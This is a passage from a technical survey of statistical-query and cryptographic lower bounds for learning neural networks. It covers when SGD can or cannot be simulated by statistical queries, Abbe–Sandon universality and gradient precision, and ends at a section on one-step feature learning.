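Shamir turns flatness into a theorem about training by assuming that the algorithm receives each gradient only up to some error ε. Suppose the variance is at most V, and take ε = V^(1/3). As in Kearns's argument for parities, the oracle returns the mean, which contains no information about w*. At a given point, this answer is valid for all but a fraction V/ε² = ε of the possible directions of w*. Over T steps, it is invalid at some step for at most a fraction Tε of the directions. For example, if V is 10⁻³⁰, then ε is 10⁻¹⁰, and after a hundred million steps the output is the same for at least 99% of the directions.

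An error of 10⁻¹⁰ is tiny, and in larger problems ε falls below machine precision. But the proof still needs errors that remove exactly the informative part of the gradient, which ordinary rounding does not do. (A proof for plain SGD on periodic targets came only in 2026, and a later section describes it.)

Shamir also proved a hardness result for a fixed target and varying input distributions. The target is a sum of ReLU neurons, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The neurons have linearly independent weight vectors, and their number grows with d, however slowly. Under an assumption about random logical formulas, no polynomial-time algorithm that is unaffected by linear changes of coordinates learns such a target for every input distribution. Gradient descent is unaffected by these changes if the user first rescales the data to have identity covariance. So neither a well-behaved input distribution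 nor a well-behaved target is enough on its own to guarantee efficient learning.

### Waves and polynomials

A network can approximate a periodic function over a limited range with a few neurons per period. Song and colleagues used this to obtain a bound for small networks and almost any loss. Their neurons are sigmoids, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1 with sharpness s. Alternating steps up and down form a wave with period 4/s. The target function applies this wave to the sum of the coordinates in a hidden subset S. It needs only about s√d neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, because the sum rarely exceeds a few multiples of √d in magnitude.

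Two such targets are almost uncorrelated if their subsets S and T differ in many places. With d = 10,000, two random subsets typically share about 2,500 coordinates, and S has about 2,500 more that are not in T. If each coordinate has variance 1, the sum of the coordinates found only in S has a standard deviation of about 50. A wave with s = 1 repeats every 4 units, so its average over those coordinates is nearly the same whatever the shared coordinates add up to. The argument works for independent coordinates from any log-concave distribution, a class that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on an interval.

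Song and colleagues deduce that a learner needs exponentially many queries if each answer is about as accurate as an average over s²d examples. This is consistent with their experiments, in which SGD did no better than a constant prediction once s√d passed a threshold. The theorem leaves open whether gradient descent succeeds with much larger batches.

*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) removed that limit for a different class, polynomials of degree p with inputs uniform on the unit sphere. A learner must make a number of correlational queries proportional to the number of candidate polynomials, even if every answer is as accurate as an average over d^Ω(p) examples, where Ω(p) means at least a constant times p. But about p log d examples contain enough information to identify the target among d^O(p) candidates.

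They also proved a version without an adversary. The learner asks a yes-or-no question about one fresh example at a time and receives the true answer, computed after Gaussian noise is added to the label. The learner still needs d^Ω(p) questions. This setting is closer to sampling than those of the bounds above, though a learner that sees a whole example gets far more than one bit from it.

Gradient descent nearly attains the bound. Vempala and Wilmes start from a network with d^O(p) random sigmoid neurons, train only the output weights, and reuse the same d^O(p) examples at every step. For a bounded odd target, the network's error is close to that of the best polynomial of degree p. However, the lower bound is superpolynomial only if p grows with d, and writing down one of the hard polynomials then takes superpolynomially many coefficients, so these polynomials are not small networks.

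### A family of exactly uncorrelated networks

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, found hard targets that are small networks of ordinary neurons, and their bound allows batches of any polynomial size. Choose a subset S of k input coordinates, and write x_S for the list of those coordinates. The network has m = 2^k neurons, one for each list w of k signs. The neuron for w computes φ(w·x_S/√k), where φ is the activation function, and its output weight is χ(w), the product of the signs in w:

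g_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w) φ(w·x_S/√k).

For S = {1, 2} and ReLU neurons, this is

g_S(x) = [max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)]/√2.

The two terms with a plus sign add up to |x₁ + x₂|, and the other two to |x₁ − x₂|. The difference between these absolute values is twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with the sign of x₁x₂, so

g_S(x) = √2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min(|x₁|, |x₂|).

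The four neurons therefore compute the parity of two signs, multiplied by a factor that falls to zero where the parity would jump.

The same symmetry holds for every k. Flipping the sign of an input x_i with i in S has the same effect as flipping w_i in every neuron. This rearranges the neurons and gives each one the opposite output weight, so g_S changes sign. Flipping an input outside S leaves g_S unchanged. For any two different subsets S and T of size k, some index i belongs to S but not to T, and flipping x_i reverses the sign of the product g_S(x)g_T(x). If the input distribution stays the same under this flip, the average of the product equals its own negative and must be zero.

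The networks are thus exactly uncorrelated under every distribution that is unchanged when single coordinates change sign, which includes every spherically symmetric one. An odd output function such as tanh preserves the symmetry and keeps the outputs between −1 and 1. (With ReLU neurons, k must be even. For odd k above 1, the neurons for w and −w combine into a linear function, and all these linear functions cancel.)

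With d = 1,000 and k = 10, each network has 1,024 neurons, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such networks. By the counting argument, a learner with tolerance 10⁻⁴ needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ correlational queries to find any function that correlates noticeably with the target. Training a network with a million parameters makes a million queries per step, so it would take 2.6 billion steps. Under the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic, this tolerance corresponds to 100 million examples. If k grows like log d, the size of each network stays polynomial in d, while the number of networks grows faster than any polynomial.

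The theorem's weakness is that the outputs may be small. Goel and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the root-mean-square output is at least e^(−O(k)), which is an inverse power of m. Always predicting zero may therefore already give a small error, and the theorem rules out only errors smaller than that.

### Cancellation in a hidden plane

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, independently proved a stronger bound that holds even at constant error. Their target depends on x only through its projection onto a hidden plane. Within that plane, the neurons' outputs cancel so that the target has zero correlation with every low-degree polynomial.

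One way to do this is to point m neurons in evenly spaced directions around a circle and alternate the signs of their output weights. The network then has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below m/2. The four-neuron network above is the case m = 4. When two hidden planes are nearly perpendicular, the correlation between their targets is at most on the order of the planes' overlap to the power m/2. Random planes in high dimension overlap very little, so there are exponentially many almost uncorrelated targets. A correlational learner must therefore use a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)) or make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries. In Goel and colleagues' bound, the exponent of d grows only like log m.

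The hardness depends on some output weights being negative. If all of them are positive, the neurons can't cancel each other, and the second-degree averages E[y(x_ix_j − E[x_ix_j])] form a matrix that is positive along the hidden directions and zero along all perpendicular ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate this matrix from a number of examples nearly proportional to d, take its leading eigenvectors, and search the small space they span. The method runs in polynomial time for up to roughly √(log d) neurons and uses only correlational queries, the same type that fails on general networks.

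### Why real-valued labels need care

Almost all these bounds restrict the queries in some way, and for noiseless real-valued labels some restriction is necessary. Suppose any two candidate functions give different outputs on almost every input, as different sigmoid networks do. A single example (x, y) then identifies the target, because only one candidate f satisfies f(x) = y. Number the candidates in binary, and let φ(x, y) be the first digit of the number assigned to the candidate that fits (x, y). This digit is the same for every example, so the average of φ is exactly 0 or 1, and a query with tolerance 0.4 can determine the digit. With 10²³ candidates, 77 such queries, one per digit, identify the target.

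In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) call this kind of algorithm "cheating" and credit Vempala and Wilmes with the observation. The learner does an enormous amount of computation in each query and relies on the exact value of y. It fails if the labels are slightly noisy, and no ordinary loss has a gradient of the same form as its queries. But it satisfies the definition of an SQ algorithm, so no general lower bound can hold for such a class.

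One way to avoid the problem is to allow only correlational queries, which can't extract the digits of y because they only multiply y by a function of x. Song and colleagues instead allow any query that is Lipschitz in the label, meaning that a change in y changes the query's value by at most λ times as much. They can drop this condition if the labels have finite precision. Goel and colleagues study classification, where the label is +1 or −1 and the network's output f_S(x) is the label's average given x. For such labels, restricting the learner to correlational queries barely weakens it, so their bound of d^Ω(log m) queries extends to all statistical queries.

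The restriction to correlational queries excludes legitimate algorithms as well as ones that cheat. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier SQ algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth, provided the neurons have no constant terms. It runs in time g(m, ε)·poly(d) for some function g of the network's size m and the target error ε, so the exponent of d does not grow with m. This algorithm can learn the hard networks constructed by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which have no constant terms. Their bound therefore applies to squared-loss gradient descent and similar methods, but not to SQ algorithms in general.

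### Fitting a single neuron to arbitrary labels

The results so far assume that a network generated the labels. In agnostic learning, the labels may be arbitrary, and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in some class. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) proved that this is hard for learners that can use any statistical query, even when the class consists of single neurons and the inputs are Gaussian.

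They show that anyone who had an efficient agnostic learner for one neuron could use it to learn the hard networks in the classification setting. The procedure improves a guess f_t(x) step by step. At each step it computes how the loss would change if the prediction at each x changed slightly, which gives a kind of residual. It then asks the single-neuron learner for a neuron that correlates with the residual almost as well as any neuron can, and moves the guess towards it:

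f_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t)f_t + γ_t · (the new neuron), with γ_t = 2/(t + 2).

The procedure is the Frank–Wolfe method, a variant of gradient descent, applied to functions instead of parameters. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so a moderate number of neurons is enough. No single neuron generated the residuals, so the procedure needs an agnostic learner. Since every step uses only statistical queries, an efficient agnostic SQ learner for one neuron would contradict the lower bound for networks.

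To learn a halfspace (the sign of a weighted sum) to within ε of the best error, a statistical-query learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−Θ(1/ε)) or exponentially many queries. Under the heuristic, this tolerance corresponds to d^Θ(1/ε) examples, while the best algorithm cited uses d^O(1/ε²). *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020) gives a similar bound of d^(c/ε) queries at tolerance d^(−c/ε), for some constant c, by hiding a distribution that matches many moments of a Gaussian.

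### Noiseless labels and two hidden layers

Until 2022, no lower bound covered all statistical queries for networks with noiseless real-valued labels, and many researchers believed that such a bound required noise. Chen and colleagues proved one without noise for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. The cheating algorithm fails on the networks they chose because those networks often give the same output on the same input.

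They start from a method by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi for turning a function of bits into a function of Gaussian inputs. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't apply a parity to the exact signs of the inputs, which jump at zero. Daniely and Vardi instead replace each sign with a steep ramp between −δ and δ. For each input, they also define a function that equals 1 on the ramp and returns to 0 at distance 2δ from zero. They subtract these functions from the parity's output and apply a final ReLU. The result is 0 if any input lies on its ramp, and exactly the parity, with values 0 and 1, if all inputs are at least 2δ from zero.

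This lets one convert a bit string and its parity into an example for the Gaussian problem by drawing a random Gaussian magnitude for each bit and attaching the corresponding sign. The warnings depend only on these numbers, so one can compute the correct new label without knowing the hidden subset. A learner for the Gaussian problem would therefore also learn parities, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do.

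Daniely and Vardi's networks need three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues need only two, because they replace the final ReLU with a weighted sum over many partial versions of the same function, much like the inclusion–exclusion formula for counting overlapping sets. This makes the networks slightly larger than polynomial in d, so Chen and colleagues add irrelevant inputs until the size is polynomial in the new dimension. Because the bound for parities is exponential, it remains superpolynomial in the new dimension and rules out every polynomial SQ algorithm.

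The lower bound on the loss is weaker for the two-layer version, which outputs zero unless at least one input lies close to a threshold. That happens rarely, so always predicting zero gives a very small loss. The theorem therefore rules out only a squared loss below some inverse polynomial in d.

The same conversion gives evidence about algorithms outside the SQ model. Chen and colleagues show that a polynomial-time learner for these networks would break Learning with Rounding, the cryptographic problem of telling rounded linear equations from random ones, in slightly more than polynomial time. For one hidden layer, *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves cryptographic hardness with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. Its targets are again periodic. They use 4R + 2 ReLU neurons to form a wave that repeats between −R and R, and Gaussian inputs rarely fall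 outside that range. As the previous section described, lattice reduction can solve closely related problems when there is almost no noise.

### Which losses the bounds cover

| Result | Inputs | Target | Queries | Cost to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | independent, log-concave | wave of about s√d sigmoids | Lipschitz in y | 2^Ω(d)/(λs²) queries at the accuracy of about s²d examples |
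| Vempala and Wilmes | uniform on the sphere | polynomial of degree p | correlational or Lipschitz | as many queries as candidates, up to a constant, at the accuracy of d^Ω(p) examples (divided by λ for Lipschitz queries) |
| Goel and colleagues, real labels | Gaussian | m ReLU or sigmoid neurons | correlational | d^Ω(log m) queries at tolerance d^(−Ω(log m)) |
| Goel and colleagues, ±1 labels | Gaussian | the same, with an odd output function | any | the same |
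| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | m ReLU neurons | correlational | tolerance d^(−Ω(m)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries |
| Goel, Gollakota and Klivans | Gaussian | arbitrary labels, compared with one ReLU neuron | any | tolerance below d^(−(1/ε)^b) or 2^(d^c)·ε queries, for constants b and c |
| Chen and colleagues | Gaussian | two hidden layers, polynomial size | any | superpolynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial |

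A correlational bound covers the squared and logistic losses, because the label enters their gradients only through a term proportional to y, but it does not cover the absolute loss. A bound for Lipschitz queries covers most smooth losses. It also leaves out the absolute loss, whose gradient jumps where the prediction equals the label, although Song and colleagues' version for finite-precision labels includes that loss. The bounds for arbitrary queries hold for every loss.

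All of these results assume that the learner receives averages with bounded errors. Goel and colleagues' result covers gradient descent with added noise but not SGD, which uses individual training examples. They add that an unconditional lower bound for SGD on arbitrary networks would prove P ≠ NP, because others had shown that SGD on a suitably designed network can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm.

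## When SGD is a statistical-query algorithm and when it is not, 2020 to 2021

An SQ lower bound applies to SGD only if an SQ algorithm can reproduce whatever SGD does. Song and colleagues assumed in 2017 that one can. In 2020 Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, proved this assumption false for SGD on single examples. With a suitably designed network, this form of SGD can match any efficient learning algorithm and can even learn parities. A follow-up paper in 2021 showed that for larger minibatches, whether an SQ algorithm can reproduce SGD depends on how finely the computer rounds the gradients.

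### A network that learns parities

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm learns a class of functions on d bits from polynomially many examples and predicts new labels with accuracy α. Abbe and Sandon proved that one can then construct, before seeing any data, a polynomial-size network that online SGD with b = 1 trains to within a gap of α that vanishes as d grows.

The network imitates the algorithm using a logic circuit made of neurons and a memory that stores each bit as the sign of a weight. SGD would normally change the circuit's weights and ruin it. To prevent this, Abbe and Sandon chose an activation function that is constant whenever its input is more than 3/2 away from zero, and arranged for every neuron in the circuit to receive inputs in that range. The derivatives are then zero, so SGD does not change the circuit's weights. To change a memory bit, the circuit opens a path from the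 corresponding weight to the output. The gradient step reverses the sign of that weight if the output is wrong. Otherwise the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays the same.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, a longer version of the same work, describes the network for parities. It has a small counter and d(d + 1) bits of memory, enough for d examples with their labels. For each new input x, the circuit checks whether x is a sum, modulo 2, of inputs already in memory. If it is, the sum of their labels gives the label of x. If not, the circuit takes a random bit g, prepares to store the pair (x, g), and outputs the opposite of g. If g is the true label, the output is wrong and the gradient step stores the pair. Otherwise, the output is right, the gradient is zero, and nothing is stored. Only correct labels therefore enter the memory,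 but about half the examples are lost.

With d = 100, the network needs 10,100 bits to store the examples and sees about 200 examples before it can predict every label. In effect, SGD carries out Gaussian elimination. The large memory is hard to avoid. Abbe and Sandon deduce from a 2016 theorem by Ran Raz that a network with far fewer than d²/log d weights of ordinary precision can't learn parities by SGD in polynomial time, even though it can represent them. Their own network has size about d² and depth proportional to log d.

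The construction doesn't rely on infinitely precise arithmetic. A version of the theorem allows an error of up to 1/(d²T) in every weight at every step, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ for d = 100 and T = 200. By the counting argument, an SQ algorithm whose answers had errors of that size would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ queries to learn parities on 100 bits. (These errors affect the weights and not the labels.)

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), one referee assumed that SGD was an SQ algorithm and asked why the paper's result didn't contradict the lower bound for parities. The explanation is that a single example provides more than an estimate of an average. Suppose a query multiplies a ±1 label by one input bit. For a parity of several bits, the true average is 0, but the value on any one example is +1 or −1. This value is useless as an estimate of the average because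 its error of 1 exceeds any small tolerance. But the deviation from the average gives information about that particular example, and Gaussian elimination needs this information.

### What averaging removes

The advantage disappears when the gradient is averaged over all inputs. The longer version considers training with exact population gradients and Gaussian noise of variance at least 2^(−d/10) in each weight update. For large d, no network of polynomial size then learns parities with accuracy above ½ + 2^(−d/10), even if training runs for almost 2^(d/10) steps. This holds for learning rates and gradient entries as large as 2^(d/10). Even exponentially small noise is enough to prevent learning, because the population gradient barely depends on which parity is the target.

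For minibatches of b fresh examples, Abbe and Sandon bound the probability of a wrong prediction from below by

½ − (J/σ)(1/b + CP)^(1/4).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. CP is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2^(−d) for parities. J is the "junk flow", the total length of the gradients that the same network would produce if the labels were random. It measures how far training could move the weights without learning anything. When b = 1, the bracket is at least 1 and the bound is usually below zero. Even if J is only ten times σ, the minibatch must contain more than 160,000 examples for the bound to be positive.

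How much SGD can change the network in each step also matters. If it changes far fewer than d/log d weights per step and stores each weight with a number of bits proportional to log d, it fails to learn parities within 2^(d/24) steps, even with b = 1. Changing on the order of d weights per step is enough. This fits the design of the parity network, which has to copy a whole example into memory in one step. The journal version, *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2023), also shows that SGD on single examples loses its universality if the initial weights and the gradients contain more noise.

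### Four relations between SGD and other learners

Abbe and Sandon concluded that a small amount of randomness in the gradients is necessary for universality in their setting. In 2021 they revised this view with Pritish Kamath, Eran Malach and Nathan Srebro. Their joint paper, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, shows that fine enough rounding can take the place of small minibatches. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning from random examples.)

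In their model of SGD, each step draws b fresh examples and computes the gradient of the squared loss on each. It clips every gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1, averages over the minibatch, and rounds each entry of the average to a multiple of the precision ρ. Rounding may change an entry by up to 3ρ/4. An entry close to a multiple of ρ is rounded to that multiple, but an adversary chooses whether to round other entries up or down. Clipping prevents a network from having gradients so large that the rounding is negligible.

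In the table, one learner "matches" another if its expected loss is at most δ higher than the other's on every data distribution. The inputs are d bits, the labels are 0 or 1, and C is an unspecified constant that may differ between rows.

| Relation | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGD matches any learner that uses n examples | bρ < 1/8 | T of order nd/δ steps and P of order T(d + log b) parameters |
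| A learner with access to examples matches SGD | none | Tb examples |
| An SQ algorithm matches SGD | bρ² > C log(TP/δ) | TP queries of tolerance ρ/8 |
| SGD matches any SQ algorithm with q queries of tolerance τ | ρ = τ/16, any b | q⌈C log(q/δ)/(bτ²)⌉ steps and two parameters per step |

If the original learner uses random bits, SGD needs one more parameter for each bit. The parameter counts are for an arbitrary differentiable function. If the original learner runs in polynomial time, a neural network of polynomial size can be used instead, though for the first row this also requires ρ to be below 1/12.

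The second row follows immediately because anyone with Tb examples can run SGD. The fourth uses averaging: if one minibatch is too small to answer a query accurately, the network repeats the query over several and averages the answers. With 1,000 queries, τ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and b = 512, each query takes about 225 × C minibatches. This result proves the easy direction of the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic for SGD itself, that about 1/τ² examples per query, up to a logarithm, are enough for some network.

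### Reading one example out of a minibatch

The first row is more surprising, because it means a learner can recover individual examples from averages over a minibatch. To show this, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues introduce minibatch statistical queries, in which the learner submits several functions at once and receives their averages over the same b fresh examples, with an error of at most τ in each average. If a function takes only the values 0 and 1, its true average is a multiple of 1/b. When τ is below 1/(2b), rounding the answer to the nearest multiple therefore gives the exact number of examples on which the function equals 1.

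A routine called SAMPLE-EXTRACT turns such counts into a complete example. With two input bits, each example is a string of three bits, the label followed by the inputs. If b = 4, τ must be below 0.125.

Suppose the first minibatch is 101, 011, 110, 000. The learner queries the fraction of strings that start with 1 and receives 0.44, which it rounds to 2/4. It therefore chooses the first bit by a fair coin toss. Suppose the toss gives 1.

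The second minibatch is 001, 010, 110, 011. The learner now makes three queries at once, for the fractions of strings that start with 1, that start with 1 and have a 1 in second place, and that start with 1 and have a 1 in third place. The answers 0.31, 0.19 and 0.08 round to 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so exactly one string starts with 1, and its other bits are 1 and 0. The routine returns 110, an example with label 1 and inputs 1 and 0.

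If no string had started with 1, the learner would have drawn another minibatch and repeated the query. If several had, it would have chosen the second bit at random in proportion to the counts, then looked for strings with that longer prefix. The result has the same distribution as a random example, because the observed frequency of each bit equals, on average, its true probability given the bits before it. The routine needs at most 10(d + 1) minibatches on average, for any b.

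It works only because several queries share a minibatch. Ke Yang had earlier proved that the honest oracle, which draws a fresh sample for every yes-or-no query, is strictly weaker than access to examples. In the toy case, if each query had used a separate minibatch, the second and third bits would have come from different strings. A gradient has P entries computed from the same minibatch, so these can provide answers to many queries about the same example.

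### Turning a gradient step into a query

SGD can ask these questions if the network has the right form. Suppose the learner wants the average of a list of functions Φ(x) over the examples with label 0, counting the other examples as zero. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues use the model

f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), starting from w = 0.

At the start, the model predicts 1 for every input. Examples with label 1 have no loss, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Each example with label 0 has an error of 1 and contributes −Φ(x). After one step with learning rate 1, w is the required average, up to rounding. To get the average over examples with label 1, the model starts by predicting 0 instead.

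The full construction contains one such block for each step. Additional parameters act as a clock that activates the blocks one after another. The answers in earlier blocks determine the functions Φ in later ones. After the last step, the model computes the prediction that the imitated learner would have made. The stored answers are less precise than the gradients by a factor of four, so the condition τ < 1/(2b) becomes ρ < 1/(8b).

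The imitation uses far more data than the original learner. Gaussian elimination on 100 bits succeeds with about 110 examples. To extract that many, SGD needs up to 222,200 steps on average, because queries for the two labels must alternate. With a batch size of b = 512, that is up to about 114 million examples. The theorem shows that SGD can learn anything other methods can learn in polynomial time, but not that it can do so with a similar amount of data.

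### When rounding hides the examples

The third row gives the condition under which SQ lower bounds hold for SGD. In the proof, an SQ oracle answers a query about one gradient entry with a value v within ρ/8 of the population average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the minibatch average is also within ρ/8 of that average, except with probability 2exp(−bρ²/128). When it is, v is within ρ/4 of the minibatch average. Rounding v to the nearest multiple of ρ adds at most ρ/2, for a total error of at most 3ρ/4, the maximum that the model of SGD permits. The rounded v is therefore a gradient entry that SGD could have received.

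Adding up the failure probabilities over TP entries gives a sufficient condition with an explicit constant:

bρ² ≥ 128 ln(4TP/δ).

When rounding removes the small differences between minibatches, an SQ algorithm can run the whole training process without seeing any individual examples.

The argument assumes that training succeeds for every permitted choice of rounding. A real computer rounds by a fixed rule, and the theorem might not apply to a network designed around that rule. The model therefore still has an adversary, but it controls only the rounding, not the sampling error.

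The theorem also doesn't prove the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic. For the smallest ρ that satisfies the condition, the tolerance ρ/8 equals √(2 ln(4TP/δ)/b). This is the sampling error of one minibatch of b examples, whereas the heuristic is usually applied to the whole sample of n = bT examples. SGD can average out much of the minibatch error over many steps, and the theorem accounts for this by using an SQ algorithm with TP queries.

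### A minibatch of 512 examples

Consider a network with a million parameters, trained for 100,000 steps with b = 512, and let δ = 0.01. Universality requires ρ < 1/4,096, or 13 bits of precision. The SQ limit requires

ρ > √(C ln(10¹³)/512), or about 0.24√C.

With the constant from the proof, the threshold is about 2.8. Gradient entries lie between −1 and 1, so no meaningful precision is coarse enough to satisfy the condition, and the theorem doesn't show that this training run is limited to what an SQ algorithm can do. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues leave open what SGD can do between the two thresholds, which here means at every precision coarser than 1/4,096.

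With the same T, P and δ, a precision of ρ = 0.1 requires minibatches of about 401,000 examples. The SQ algorithm then makes 10¹¹ queries with tolerance 0.0125. Since learning parities on 100 bits takes about 2 × 10²⁶ queries at this tolerance, no network of that size can learn all of them under these conditions, whatever its architecture or initialisation. This lower bound is proved for SGD with real sampling error, but it requires huge minibatches and very coarse rounding.

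Common number formats are much finer. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, so training in that format with b = 512 falls well within the universal range. Some training uses only a few bits, which is closer to the SQ range, but reaching that range also requires a large b. So for typical settings, these theorems don't turn an SQ lower bound into a lower bound for SGD on every network.

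### Using the full sample at every step

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues also consider gradient descent on a fixed sample, where every step uses the same n examples and there is no randomness after the sample is drawn. If ρ < 1/(8n), it can also match any learner that uses n examples. It needs on the order of nd steps and, unlike the minibatch version, adds no error δ.

Extraction is simpler when the sample never changes. The learner counts the examples that begin with 1, then those that begin with 11, and so on, splitting each group until it has identified every string. This takes at most n(d + 1) counts. The number of bits of precision required grows slowly with the sample size, and a million examples require 23. With minibatches, the required precision depends only on b, not on the total number of examples.

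The result shows that training can go beyond statistical queries without SGD's randomness, provided the gradient retains the effect of a single example. One example changes an average over n examples by an amount of order 1/n, and sufficiently precise arithmetic can preserve this change.

In the other direction, an SQ algorithm with TP queries of tolerance ρ/8 can match full-batch gradient descent if

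nρ² > C(TP log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)).

The required sample size now depends directly on the number of queries rather than on its logarithm. Because training reuses the sample, the proof must cover every sequence of rounded answers that training could produce, and there are exponentially many in TP. With T = 100,000, P = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, the constants in the proof give a sample size of about 2.6 × 10¹⁶. It remains open whether full-batch gradient descent with a fixed, coarse precision can match every sample-based learner if the network and the number of steps may grow polynomially.

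The most common practice is to draw minibatches repeatedly from a fixed training set. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues expect similar results for it but don't work them out. (Later work on reused data found gains on much more ordinary networks.)

### What universality means for ordinary networks

The positive theorems start with a learning algorithm and then choose a network and initial weights to imitate it. The NeurIPS referee who asked about parities also objected that a "universal" method should work without knowing the algorithm in advance. Abbe and Sandon partly answer this by showing that, for any fixed c, one initialisation works for every problem that some algorithm can learn with at most d^c examples and d^c time per example, because the network can imitate a single master algorithm that learns them all. The guarantee is asymptotic, so for a given problem it may hold only when d is very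 large.

A stronger claim, that one practical network can learn every efficiently computable function of a given number of bits, would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues explain that any single computable function is learnable, because an algorithm can ignore the data and return that function. A network that could learn every learnable function would therefore have to learn all of these, including the ones cryptographers design to look random.

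The networks in the proofs are also very different from those people train. Their initial weights encode a complete program and a blank memory instead of being random. The 2021 construction uses an activation function with five linear pieces, including a flat one in the middle, so that rounding errors don't gradually change the program. Ordinary ReLU neurons would work too, but only if the designer froze some of the weights.

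In experiments, ordinary training of standard networks fails to learn parities, as the SQ lower bound predicts. Barzilai and Shamir conclude from the synthetic network that the bound doesn't fully explain this failure. Since it doesn't apply to SGD on every network, a full explanation must also involve the architecture or the initial weights.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues draw a similar lesson and suggest studying restricted initialisations. They cite two results from 2021. The first shows that requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can already change what gradient descent can learn. The second shows that under certain regularity conditions on the architecture and initialisation, gradient descent can learn only functions with a hierarchical structure.

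Abbe and Sandon had proposed a more specific test in the longer version of their paper. It uses the average squared correlation between the target and the function represented by an untrained, fully connected network with random Gaussian weights. They conjecture that if this average shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in d, then polynomially many steps of gradient descent or SGD will fail to learn the target, even without added noise.

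## Learning a representation in one gradient step: Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022

The networks in the universality theorems start from weights that encode a complete program. Damian and colleagues studied what gradient descent can do from random weights when the label depends on a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. They proved that one large gradient step can find those directions if the target has a suitable quadratic part. They also used the counting lemma to show that, without such a part, the problem can be much harder for learners restricted to correlational queries.

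The inputs are Gaussian, and the target f* is a multi-index model with a polynomial link function of degree p and r hidden directions, which span the hidden subspace. The target is scaled so that E[f*(x)²] = 1, and each label is f*(x) plus or minus a fixed amount of noise. Both r and p are small, while the input dimension d is large.

### Why fixed features need about d^p examples

Much of the theory of neural networks at the time treated them as kernel methods. A kernel method predicts a weighted sum of the values K(x_i, x), where K is a fixed function that measures the similarity between a training input x_i and the new input x. A very wide network can behave in the same way if its initial weights are large enough, because training then barely moves any single weight and a linear approximation around the starting point describes the network well. In this kernel regime, also called the neural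 tangent kernel (NTK) or lazy regime, training only changes how the network combines features that the random initial weights have already determined. A simpler relative, the random-features model, freezes the first layer and trains only the output weights.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved a sharp limit for such methods. Suppose the similarity K(x_i, x) depends only on the angle between the two inputs, as it does for fully connected networks of any depth in the kernel regime. With fewer than about d^(k+1) examples, the method can fit at most the part of the target of degree k or lower. For example, learning x₁³ − 3x₁ takes about d³ examples, or a billion when d = 1,000, even though this function depends on only one coordinate. The inputs in the theorem lie on a sphere of radius √d, but a Gaussian vector in high dimension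 has almost exactly that length. Damian and colleagues use the same limit for Gaussian inputs.

The limit follows from counting dimensions. With n training examples, every learned predictor is a combination of the same n functions K(x_i, x). On the sphere, the polynomials of degree p that are uncorrelated with all lower degrees form a space of about d^p/p! dimensions. Because the kernel has no preferred direction, the n functions capture at most a fraction n·p!/d^p of the target's degree-p part, on average over the training inputs. For d = 1,000 and p = 4, a million examples capture at most about 1/42,000 of that part.

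The limit holds for every fixed target, so having only a few relevant directions doesn't help a kernel method. A network that adapts its features to the data might avoid this limit. Experiments also suggested that the kernel account was incomplete. Damian and colleagues cite one on the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which the kernel version of a deep network lost more than 20% in test accuracy compared with the trained network.

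### The algorithm

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

Each output weight a_j starts at +1 or −1 at random, each bias b_j at 0, and each w_j as a random Gaussian vector of length about 1. The neurons come in pairs with the same w_j and opposite a_j, so the network initially outputs exactly 0. Training then has four stages:

1. Estimate the mean label α and the linear part β, which is the average of y·x over the sample, and subtract α + β·x from every label.
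2. Take one gradient step on the first-layer weights, with a learning rate η of about √d and weight decay 1/η.
3. Draw a new bias for each neuron from a standard Gaussian.
4. Train only the output weights, by gradient descent with weight decay, and add α + β·x back to the prediction.

Weight decay normally shrinks the weights slightly at each step, by adding a small multiple of the weights to the gradient. Here it is strong enough to erase them. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights and G the gradient of the loss, the step gives

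W − η(G + W/η) = −ηG.

The new weights are therefore a multiple of the gradient alone. Any remnant of the initial weights would act as noise, because a random vector in d dimensions lies almost entirely outside the hidden subspace.

### What the first gradient contains

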